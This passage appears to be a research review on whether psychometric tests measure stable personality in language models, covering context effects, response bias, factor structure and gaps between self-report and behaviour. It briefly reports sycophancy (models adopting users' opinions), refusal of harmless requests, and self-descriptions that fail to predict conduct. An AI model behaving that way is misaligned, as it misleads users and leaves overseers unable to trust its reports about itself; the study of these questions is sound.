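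The best evidence on newer models without an assigned role comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five to the writing task, so newer and more capable models don't necessarily have more stable preferences.

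Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, including gains of money, rescued animals and the model's own shutdown. The full rankings from different writing tasks correlated at .96 on average, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions. Two profiles can therefore correlate at close to 1 even when the judgments that matter most to a developer have changed.

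### Describing a place or a life event

*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's personality scores change when the prompt describes new circumstances. The descriptions covered six places, such as a bar and a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage and unemployment. Four models and two agent systems (software that runs a model through a series of steps) took a 60-question Big Five inventory before and after reading a description. Each trait is scored from 12 to 60.

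In the neutral condition, the scores repeated fairly well. The ICC for a single run was .67 for GPT-4o-mini, .87 for Claude Sonnet 4 and .96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a described situation, the ICCs fell to .64, .79 and .86. These figures probably overstate the models' consistency, because Yu and colleagues reran any trial whose averaged ICC was below .8 and used a temperature of 0.2, which suppresses much of the variation in answers.

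Some of the shifts were large. After reading about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness after negative events. Places usually had weaker effects, although Gemini's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in some of them.

The software around a model also affected its scores. When the prompt named a place, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. Both agent systems ran on this same model, but in one of them, AutoGen, the drop approached 20 points for several places. Someone comparing two releases could therefore mistake a difference in agent software for a difference between the models.

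The prompt probably explains part of these shifts. It included an instruction to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", a warning that the place and event might influence the model's reactions, and some of the model's earlier scores and answers. This is close to asking the model to play a divorced person, so the result is weak evidence that a model's default character would change if a user happened to mention a divorce. Yu and colleagues also conclude that models often change far more than people do after the same events, but their numbers don't support a precise comparison. Their table of coefficients lists an average shift of only .07 for Claude Sonnet 4 after divorce, which is hard to reconcile with the drops of more than 12 points reported in the text.

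In another experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned GPT-4o-mini a personality before describing the situation. The model followed these instructions closely, scoring 52.5 on extraversion when told to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when told to be the opposite. The divorce then lowered the high score by 3.3 points and raised the low one by 0.7. They interpret this as the assigned personality moderating the change, but some of the difference may arise simply because a score near the top of a scale has more room to fall than to rise.

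### Over a long conversation

A model may begin every conversation the same way and still drift as each one continues. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) therefore treats stability between conversations and stability within a conversation as separate properties. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured both in seven models. They told the models to play someone with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no role.

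In the first experiment, each model described a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, with 50 separate runs per condition. Three of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also rated every description, including their own, without seeing the role. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists (ICC = .95).

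The assigned role explained 92% of the variance in the self-reports, and about 7% remained unexplained. But the roles ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, so the variance between them was large by design. The condition without a role is more relevant to comparing checkpoints, and its standard deviation across runs was 0.88 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.2 and 8.9 points. A 5-point difference between two runs would therefore be strong evidence of a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but little evidence of one in DeepSeek V3.2.

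The second experiment placed each model in an 18-turn conversation with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions. The model completed the questionnaire at turns 6, 12 and 18, and the observers rated everything it had written so far:

| Assigned symptoms | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
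| Moderate | Self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No role | Self-report | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| No role | Observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but observers saw weaker symptoms in the high-symptom and moderate-symptom roles. One likely reason is that the model can fill in the questionnaire directly from the role description in its prompt, whereas observers see only how it talks. Observer ratings for the high-symptom role fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

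Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the role may not have faded. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave symptoms less chance to appear, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Agreement among the raters also fell, from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Without a role, neither measure changed much, but the models reported moderate symptoms that observers hardly saw, so a repeatable self-description may not describe how a model behaves.

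*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that 30% of its combinations of question and condition produced exactly the same score in all 50 separate runs, but that self-reported symptoms rose in four of five models over nine neutral exchanges.

*Stick to your Role!* shows that characters can become more alike while each appears stable. As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, the rank-order correlation for the Tolkien characters Mixtral played fell from .42 to about .16, while each character's profile stayed as consistent between topics as before. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters had drifted toward a similar set of values, which measuring only the profiles would not have revealed.

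Consistency within a conversation can also be misleading. Lin points out that a model's earlier replies stay in its context and influence the later ones. If an accident of wording produced the first answer, the model may keep to that answer to stay coherent. Ten consistent answers in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of a disposition than ten from separate conversations.

### Whether a repeatable profile belongs to the model

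Yu and colleagues take the repeatable scores in their neutral condition as evidence of a "native personality", a baseline from which circumstances move the model. Lin is more sceptical and calls repeated questioning "prompt archaeology", because it may only reveal which features of a prompt produce consistent text. Scores can also repeat because they have reached the top of the scale, as a clinical thermometer's reading would in boiling water.

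*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* takes the sceptical argument further, claiming that every prompt puts the model into some perspective, so there is no neutral state to measure. Trhlik and colleagues provide some support for this. All five of their models favoured Global North countries more when given no writing task than they did on average across the five conditions. The plain prompt that most researchers treat as a baseline therefore had its own effect.

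Both views predict that an identical prompt will give similar scores, so testing between them means changing the context. Mixtral's values correlated at .84 between unrelated topics, which should not have happened if the prompt alone determined the profile. Something in the weights therefore persists, but it needn't be distinctive to one model. Much of the .96 correlation that Trhlik and colleagues found comes from preferences that most models share, such as saving a life over receiving money.

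A better test is whether models rank in the same order across conditions. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write essays and other texts in the same five conditions, then used automatic classifiers to score the texts on 11 emotions and personality traits. Agreement between the five rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for perfect), averaged .66, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about .58 between pairs of conditions. The models differed very little on most traits, so small disturbances could easily change their order. Still, the correlation is well above zero, which suggests that the models have different defaults, though a single context gives only a rough measure of them.

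*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes defining a model's trait as a distribution over many runs, with a mean and a spread. The results on context suggest that the runs should cover many situations as well. If r is the average correlation between two contexts, the reliability of an average over k contexts is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Averaging over five contexts raises the reliability from r = .58 to about .87. Repeating one prompt hundreds of times removes only sampling randomness, so a comparison of checkpoints would still depend on which context the researcher chose.

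## Whether personality scores reflect a trait or a habit of answering

A steady personality score could come from a steady trait or from a steady way of filling in questionnaires. For example, a model that chose the highest number on every question would get the same scores each time, whatever the context or topic. Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. Averaging over many contexts doesn't remove a bias that appears in all of them.

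### Forward- and reverse-keyed items

Questionnaire designers distinguish a trait from a habit of answering by including some items where agreement indicates more of the trait and others where it indicates less. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreeing with it indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it indicates less. An anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas a respondent who agrees with everything will agree with both.

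Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so reverse items flip the effect of the trait but not the effect of the bias.

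Suppose a model has a true neuroticism of 2 on a 1-to-5 scale and a bias that raises every answer by 1. Ignoring noise, its answer to "I worry about things" is 3 + (2 − 3) + 1 = 3, and its answer to the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool" is 3 − (2 − 3) + 1 = 5. Standard scoring subtracts reverse-keyed answers from 6, which turns the 5 into a 1. The first item's score is then 1 too high and the second's is 1 too low, so they average to the true value of 2. The researcher can recover the bias by averaging the two raw answers and subtracting the midpoint of the scale: (3 + 5)/2 − 3 = 1.

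The same reasoning shows whether the members of a group differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. Over many items the noise largely averages out, and a respondent's mean raw answers are

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means, and the two means correlate at −1. If they differ only in bias, both means rise together and correlate at +1. When the trait and the bias vary independently, with variances σ_θ² and σ_b², the covariance of the two means is σ_b² − σ_θ². Each mean has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ², so the correlation is

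ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging this gives (1 + ρ)/2 as the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias. Bias therefore contributes more than the trait when the correlation ρ is positive, and less when it is negative.

### What distinguishes one model's answers from another's

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 finished assistants. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The researchers asked each item in a new conversation at temperature zero and counted each model as one respondent. They compared the models with people using an existing set of answers from 20,993 respondents.

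| Correlation between forward and reverse means | 56 models | 95% interval for models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | .58 to .83 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | .45 to .77 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | .69 to .88 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | .42 to .75 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | .51 to .80 | −.82 |

The formula attributes 84% of the variation in neuroticism scores between models to bias, compared with 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

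Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Leaving out those models lowered the correlations only to between +.55 and +.74. Language models sometimes mishandle negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but dropping the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation changed no correlation by more than .08.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from developers training assistants to agree with people, because some models lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement. They don't have a conclusive explanation.

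The 81% to 90% is the share of the differences between models' scores that comes from bias, so it depends on both the size of the bias and how much the models differ in the trait. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across models. Bias then accounts for about 84% of the variation if the trait's standard deviation is 0.3 points, but 50% if it is also 0.7. The high share could therefore reflect a modest bias among models with similar traits, and it does not mean that 84% of any one model's score is bias.

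The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and among the open ones bias fell only weakly with size. The typical proprietary model was as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Correlations among the ten proprietary models were still positive, but ten models are too few for a reliable correlation. The results are therefore strongest for small and medium-sized open models, which are also the ones whose training checkpoints researchers can most often obtain.

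### How the choice of items can produce a profile

Under this response model, a respondent's expected score depends on the proportion p of reverse-keyed items in the test:

expected score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels out of the score when half the items are reverse-keyed. If no items are reverse-keyed, the score is the trait plus the whole bias, and if all are, it is the trait minus the whole bias.

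Suppose a model is exactly average on every trait (θ = 3) and has a bias of +0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items for extraversion and only the reverse items for neuroticism would score it at 3.8 and 2.2, which describes someone outgoing and calm. Choosing the opposite items would produce 2.2 and 3.8, which describes someone withdrawn and anxious, even though the model answers the same way in both cases.

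Meyer and colleagues made this comparison on 14 scales and tasks that contain both kinds of item. Their index of bias, which is half the gap between the forward-only and reverse-only scores, was .09 for the average person and ranged from .15 to .99 in the models. It averaged .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open ones. Averaging over many people lowers the human figure, because some people's tendency to agree cancels much of other people's tendency to disagree. Even so, the models' bias is large enough that two studies of the same model could report different characters because they used different questionnaires.

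Response bias also inflates reliability. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, is high when respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. On an all-forward test, both the trait and the bias contribute to this pattern, giving each pair of items a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b². For a forward item and a reverse item whose answer has been flipped, the covariance is σ_θ² − σ_b². A balanced test has about as many mixed pairs as matching ones, so the bias roughly cancels, leaving only the consistency due to the trait.

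To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments that measure attitudes to risk, bringing the total to 29. Some were questionnaires, and others were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. Tasks can have forward and reverse items too. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that habitually picks B looks like a risk-taker, so a balanced task makes A the riskier option half the time.

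Among the models, the higher an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between its items (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha ran from .85 to .96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha fell to −.52 on one behavioural task. Among people, the relationship was weaker (r = −.41), and answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments. The researchers tried ten ways of presenting the items, and the pattern in models held in all of them, with correlations from −.83 to −.95.

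### Whether the Big Five hold together in models

A personality test can also fail because its items don't group into the traits it is supposed to measure. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which identifies sets of items whose answers vary together across respondents. In people, there are typically five sets, which correspond to the Big Five traits.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ran the largest check of this kind on models. They first found that the original items of five Big Five questionnaires did not suit language models well enough, but that versions adapted for models could reach an adequate standard. They then gave the best of the questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least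 .92 between them.

If four of the five traits rise and fall together across models, a five-trait profile contains little more than two independent pieces of information about how one model differs from another. A high correlation between two checkpoints' profiles would then be weaker evidence of stability than the number of traits suggests.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on socially desirable traits. The group's earlier review, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), similarly found that most published studies describe models as open, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. The 81% to 90% figure is based on differences between models, and a shift that all models share does not add to those differences.

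Some of this apparent desirability depends on how the items are worded. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's answers shifted toward the desirable end by 0.81 points on a standard questionnaire, but by only 0.38 points when every item was reverse-keyed, meaning reworded in the opposite direction. If the shift reflected only how favorably GPT-4 presented itself, it should have been similar in both versions.

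Researchers began to question the structure of these tests soon after they started giving them to chatbots. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. They measured "agree bias" as the average score on forward items minus the average on reverse items, after flipping the reverse answers. In the notation above, this is (θ + b) − (θ − b), or 2b. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4 had a larger bias than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

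Sühr and colleagues then had the models answer a second questionnaire while playing 100 different people. The answers did not form the five human groups in any model, although alpha ranged from .70 to .94. The five-trait model scored .24 to .58 for the language models on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual standard. It scored only .71 for people on a related questionnaire, so the test was demanding.

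Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), could not recover the Big Five from OpenAI models playing assigned characters, most likely because the traits were too strongly correlated. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), compared 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. A test of six personality traits produced a plausible structure in people but not in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

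Peereboom and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in that design when they ask whether a model is more like one individual or a population. Four hundred answers from one person would differ mostly because of mood and carelessness, and nobody would expect them to reveal the Big Five. Repeated answers from one model are no better suited to revealing these traits. Meyer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each model as one respondent.

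### The case for valid personality scores

The main evidence that personality scores reflect a trait comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, who tested 18 models and concluded that some give reliable and valid scores under specific prompts. Their work appeared in 2023 as *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, and a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

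Each model took the IPIP-NEO-300 and a shorter, 44-item Big Five questionnaire 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing each item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. In GPT-4o, alpha was at least .95 for every trait on the longer questionnaire. Its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average, which was .48 higher than the correlations between different traits. Scores also correlated as expected with tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

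Response bias can't easily explain the high alphas, because the IPIP-NEO-300, which Meyer and colleagues also used, has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items. If the 1,250 sets of answers had differed only in how readily GPT-4o agreed, the effects on forward and reverse items would have cancelled out, so the model must have been responding to the items' content.

The two studies measure different kinds of variation, however, so both sets of findings can be true. Meyer and colleagues compared many models in their default state, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues compared many prompts given to one model. The second study's results show that a capable model can answer as a consistent person when given a description. They don't show that GPT-4o's default character differs from another model's, or that a questionnaire could detect such a difference.

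Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the models write social media posts, and compared the posts' personality scores with the questionnaire scores. The correlation averaged .67, above the .38 found in people. But the prompts told the models how strongly to express each trait, on a nine-level scale. A model that follows that instruction in both the questionnaire and the posts will produce a high correlation whatever its default character is.

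The studies disagree less about factor structure than they appear to. Serapio-García and colleagues did not use factor analysis as a formal test, partly because they had reused the same 50 descriptions many times, so the answers did not vary as those of a random sample of people would. In an exploratory analysis, more than 72% of the items fell into the expected groups for GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the study, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The human factor structure therefore appears partially in the more capable models when they play varied characters, while Zierahn and colleagues did not find it across the default answers of 244 models.

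In the base versions of Llama 2, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had a correlation of about zero, compared with .59 to .82 in the chat versions. Some of the shift toward desirable scores after instruction tuning may therefore come from better comprehension of the questions rather than a change in the trait.

### Differences that remain when bias is removed

None of this shows that models lack distinctive characters. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that response bias could not produce. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, exciting or moral each word was. They rated each word five times, for about 75 million ratings in all. The analysis splits each rating into

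yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

where μ is the overall average, τᵢ is what all the models agree on about word i, βⱼ is model j's general tendency to rate high or low, and εᵢⱼₖ is the noise in one repetition. The remaining term, ιᵢⱼ, is what is peculiar to this model's view of this word. For example, a model might rate most words as slightly exciting but rate "thunder" much higher than its own habits and the other models' ratings would predict.

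On average, these peculiarities made up 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 scales than from other models' peculiarities.

Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist in other contexts and whether they predict behaviour. The five repetitions used the same prompt, so some of the 16.9% may come from its wording. Still, the study shows that models can differ in the content of their answers even when standard personality tests mostly measure how they use the scale. The tests may cover the wrong topics. For example, "I like to go to parties" is an odd item for a language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire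 built from model behaviours, whose five factors replicate and are distinct from the Big Five.

### Stable bias in studies of training

A response bias that persists through training can make a changing trait look stable. Suppose several model lineages take a caution test after SFT and again at the end of post-training, and agreeing with any item raises the score. Response bias accounts for 85% of the variance in scores between lineages, and caution accounts for 15%. If training leaves each lineage's bias unchanged but makes its final level of caution unrelated to its earlier level, the rank-order correlation is still .85. Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve this, because the bias is as consistent between tests as a stable trait would be.

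Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps its direction and size from one scale to another, especially within a single questionnaire, but is less consistent between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. They tested only finished models, so how far a bias lasts from one checkpoint to the next remains unknown. Researchers who study training normally give every checkpoint the same questionnaire, and a lasting bias would inflate measured stability most in that case.

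The bias can also change while the trait stays the same. If fine-tuning raises a model's bias from 0.2 to 0.8, its caution score will rise by 0.6 points on an all-forward test, by 0.3 on a test with a quarter of its items reversed, and not at all on a balanced test.

The bias can also raise profile correlations when the traits in a questionnaire have different proportions of reverse items. It adds (1 − 2p)b to each trait's score, where p is that trait's proportion of reverse items and b is the size of the bias, and so gives the profile a shape of its own. Two checkpoints with the same bias will share that shape even if their traits have nothing in common.

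A researcher can check for all of this with little extra work by reporting the forward and reverse means separately at each checkpoint and calculating the trait and the bias from them. For tests without reverse items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the questions, though nobody has yet tested whether this works. Reversing it on every question did not remove the problem in their experiments. Similarly, in behavioural tests with labelled options, the cautious choice should be A as often as B.

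## Whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour

Even when a questionnaire is free of response bias, a model's description of itself may be wrong. A model could rate itself as cautious on every item and then help with any risky request. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's self-reports (its answers to questions about itself) with its behaviour on separate tasks.

### Questions written for language models

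Most early comparisons used human personality tests, so a poor match between self-description and behaviour could mean either that models describe themselves badly or that human traits are the wrong thing to ask them about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, tests the second explanation with 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with users and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 are statements that the model rates from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

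Factor analysis sorted 100 of the statements into five traits:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original, confident and opinionated answers
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

This is a good test by the usual internal standards. The same five traits appeared in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each trait.

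To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each request from every model, or 2,500 in all. Three judge models rated the answers on the five traits, except those from their own developer's models. A group of 151 people also rated a sample of 300 answers. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
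|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions matched the human ratings hardly at all. The 95% interval for the average of .09 runs from −.07 to .18. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of r puts two randomly chosen models in the right order with probability

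½ + arcsin(r) / π

At r = .09 this is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. For verbosity, at r = .40, it is 63%.

Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap between them and the self-reports. For responsiveness, the human ratings have a reliability of .47 and the self-reports about .97. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation of .18 by √(.47 × .97), which gives about .26, still a weak correlation. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, and judge models agreed with them, but the self-reports had a slightly negative correlation with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but human raters placed it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

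Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation that rises from .40 to .71 after correction. But the interval around the uncorrected figure runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming the correlation would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's answers (r = .12), though it was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered to do more (r = .35). The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias may affect it.

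The questionnaire's format may partly explain the poor results. The statements and the described situations were meant to cover the same behaviours, yet the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (r = −.07). A model may respond differently to a rating scale than to a user's request. That would be a narrower failing than having no accurate self-description, but the rating scale would still be just as poor a predictor of behaviour.

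### Why agreement between models can mislead

Many studies rely on judge models alone because human raters are slow and expensive. For responsiveness, this would have led to the wrong conclusion. Models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings, which looks like good evidence that the self-reports are valid, but at only .18 with people's ratings of the same models.

A short calculation shows why these numbers are suspicious. Suppose that self-reports, judges and people all measure one underlying trait, and that their scores correlate with it at a, b and c. If they have nothing else in common, the correlations between them are

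self-report and judges = ab

judges and people = bc

self-report and people = ac

Multiplying the first two correlations, .53 and .59, gives ab²c, or about .31. Because b² is at most 1, ab²c cannot be larger than ac when all three values are positive, so the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least about .31. The observed value is .18, so self-reports and judges may share something that people do not, possibly a common idea of what a good assistant is like. A model could describe itself to match that idea, and a judge trained on similar material could favour answers that fit it.

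The evidence for this is suggestive. With only 25 models, the shortfall from .31 to .18 could be chance, and the difference between .53 and .18 only just passes a significance test (p = .042) that does not correct for the number of traits. If the shared bias is real, the usual precautions won't remove it. Averaging several judges cancels only the errors they don't share, and controlling for the length and formatting of the answers did not weaken the link between self-reports and judges. Judges do have one obvious bias. Their verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with the number of words in an answer, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

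### Human questionnaires and behaviour

Earlier studies had found a similar gap with questionnaires written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 finished assistants a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then tested the assistants on tasks adapted from psychology, which measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, the accuracy of stated confidence, and readiness to adopt a user's opinion on a moral dilemma. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, and chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its trait–task pairs running in the predicted direction.

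Assigning models a personality changed their self-reports much more than their behaviour. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as far more agreeable but deferred to users' opinions about as often as before. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that assigned personalities carry over into social media posts, so a role may affect a model's writing style more than its decisions.

Han and colleagues also compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions gave more consistent self-reports on five of six traits, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those seen in people. Post-training can therefore make a model's self-description more coherent without making it a good predictor of behaviour.

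However, the design made a strong result unlikely. Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, across 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. Each model's weights stayed the same, so much of the variation in its scores was probably noise. Even in people, the Big Five predict specific actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided the first problem by comparing different models, and the second by choosing tests closer to the behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. For sexism, the matching behaviour was using stereotyped language in reference letters for men and women. For racism, it was recommending better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users, and for moral values, it was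 giving advice on everyday dilemmas.

Models' scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (r = .47). But the scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with the matching behaviour, and those for moral values had at best a weak positive correlation with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women used many words such as "warm" and "generous". Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but showed more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

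Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well the model recognises a sensitive question. A model that rejects every offensive statement would also produce the expected correlations between tests, so those correlations are poor evidence that the tests are valid. The negative results are also tentative, because each questionnaire had only one matching task and reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test after the reversal.

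### Specific intentions instead of broad traits

Asking a model what it intends to do in a particular card game may be more useful for predicting its behaviour than asking whether it is cautious. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention, and the intention predicts the action. Questions based on the theory name the action and the situation. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

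The team asked 11 models such questions about four tasks like those in the earlier study. They tested each model under 54 conditions, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two policies the questions described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The task followed either in the same conversation or in a new one. The first two columns of figures show how well self-reports predicted behaviour. The last shows whether behaviour stayed the same when the questionnaire was not in the conversation.

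| | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (accuracy of stated confidence) | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy (adopting the user's opinion) | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, close to the human level. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only .06 to .07 on the same tasks. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average for the specific questions to .25.

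The same-conversation figures probably overstate what a model can report about itself, because the questions also influence the model. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it without being told to. The questionnaire then shapes both the answers and the later behaviour. This best explains the result for sycophancy, where the correlation vanished once the task moved to a new conversation. The −.02 in the last column compares behaviour after the questionnaire with behaviour without it. It suggests that the questionnaire had changed how readily the models gave way, and doesn't mean that sycophancy is random.

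The link held up better for honesty, where self-reports still predicted behaviour at .53 in separate conversations. The researchers call this provisional, because the two policies in their honesty questions were not true opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable between conversations, but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

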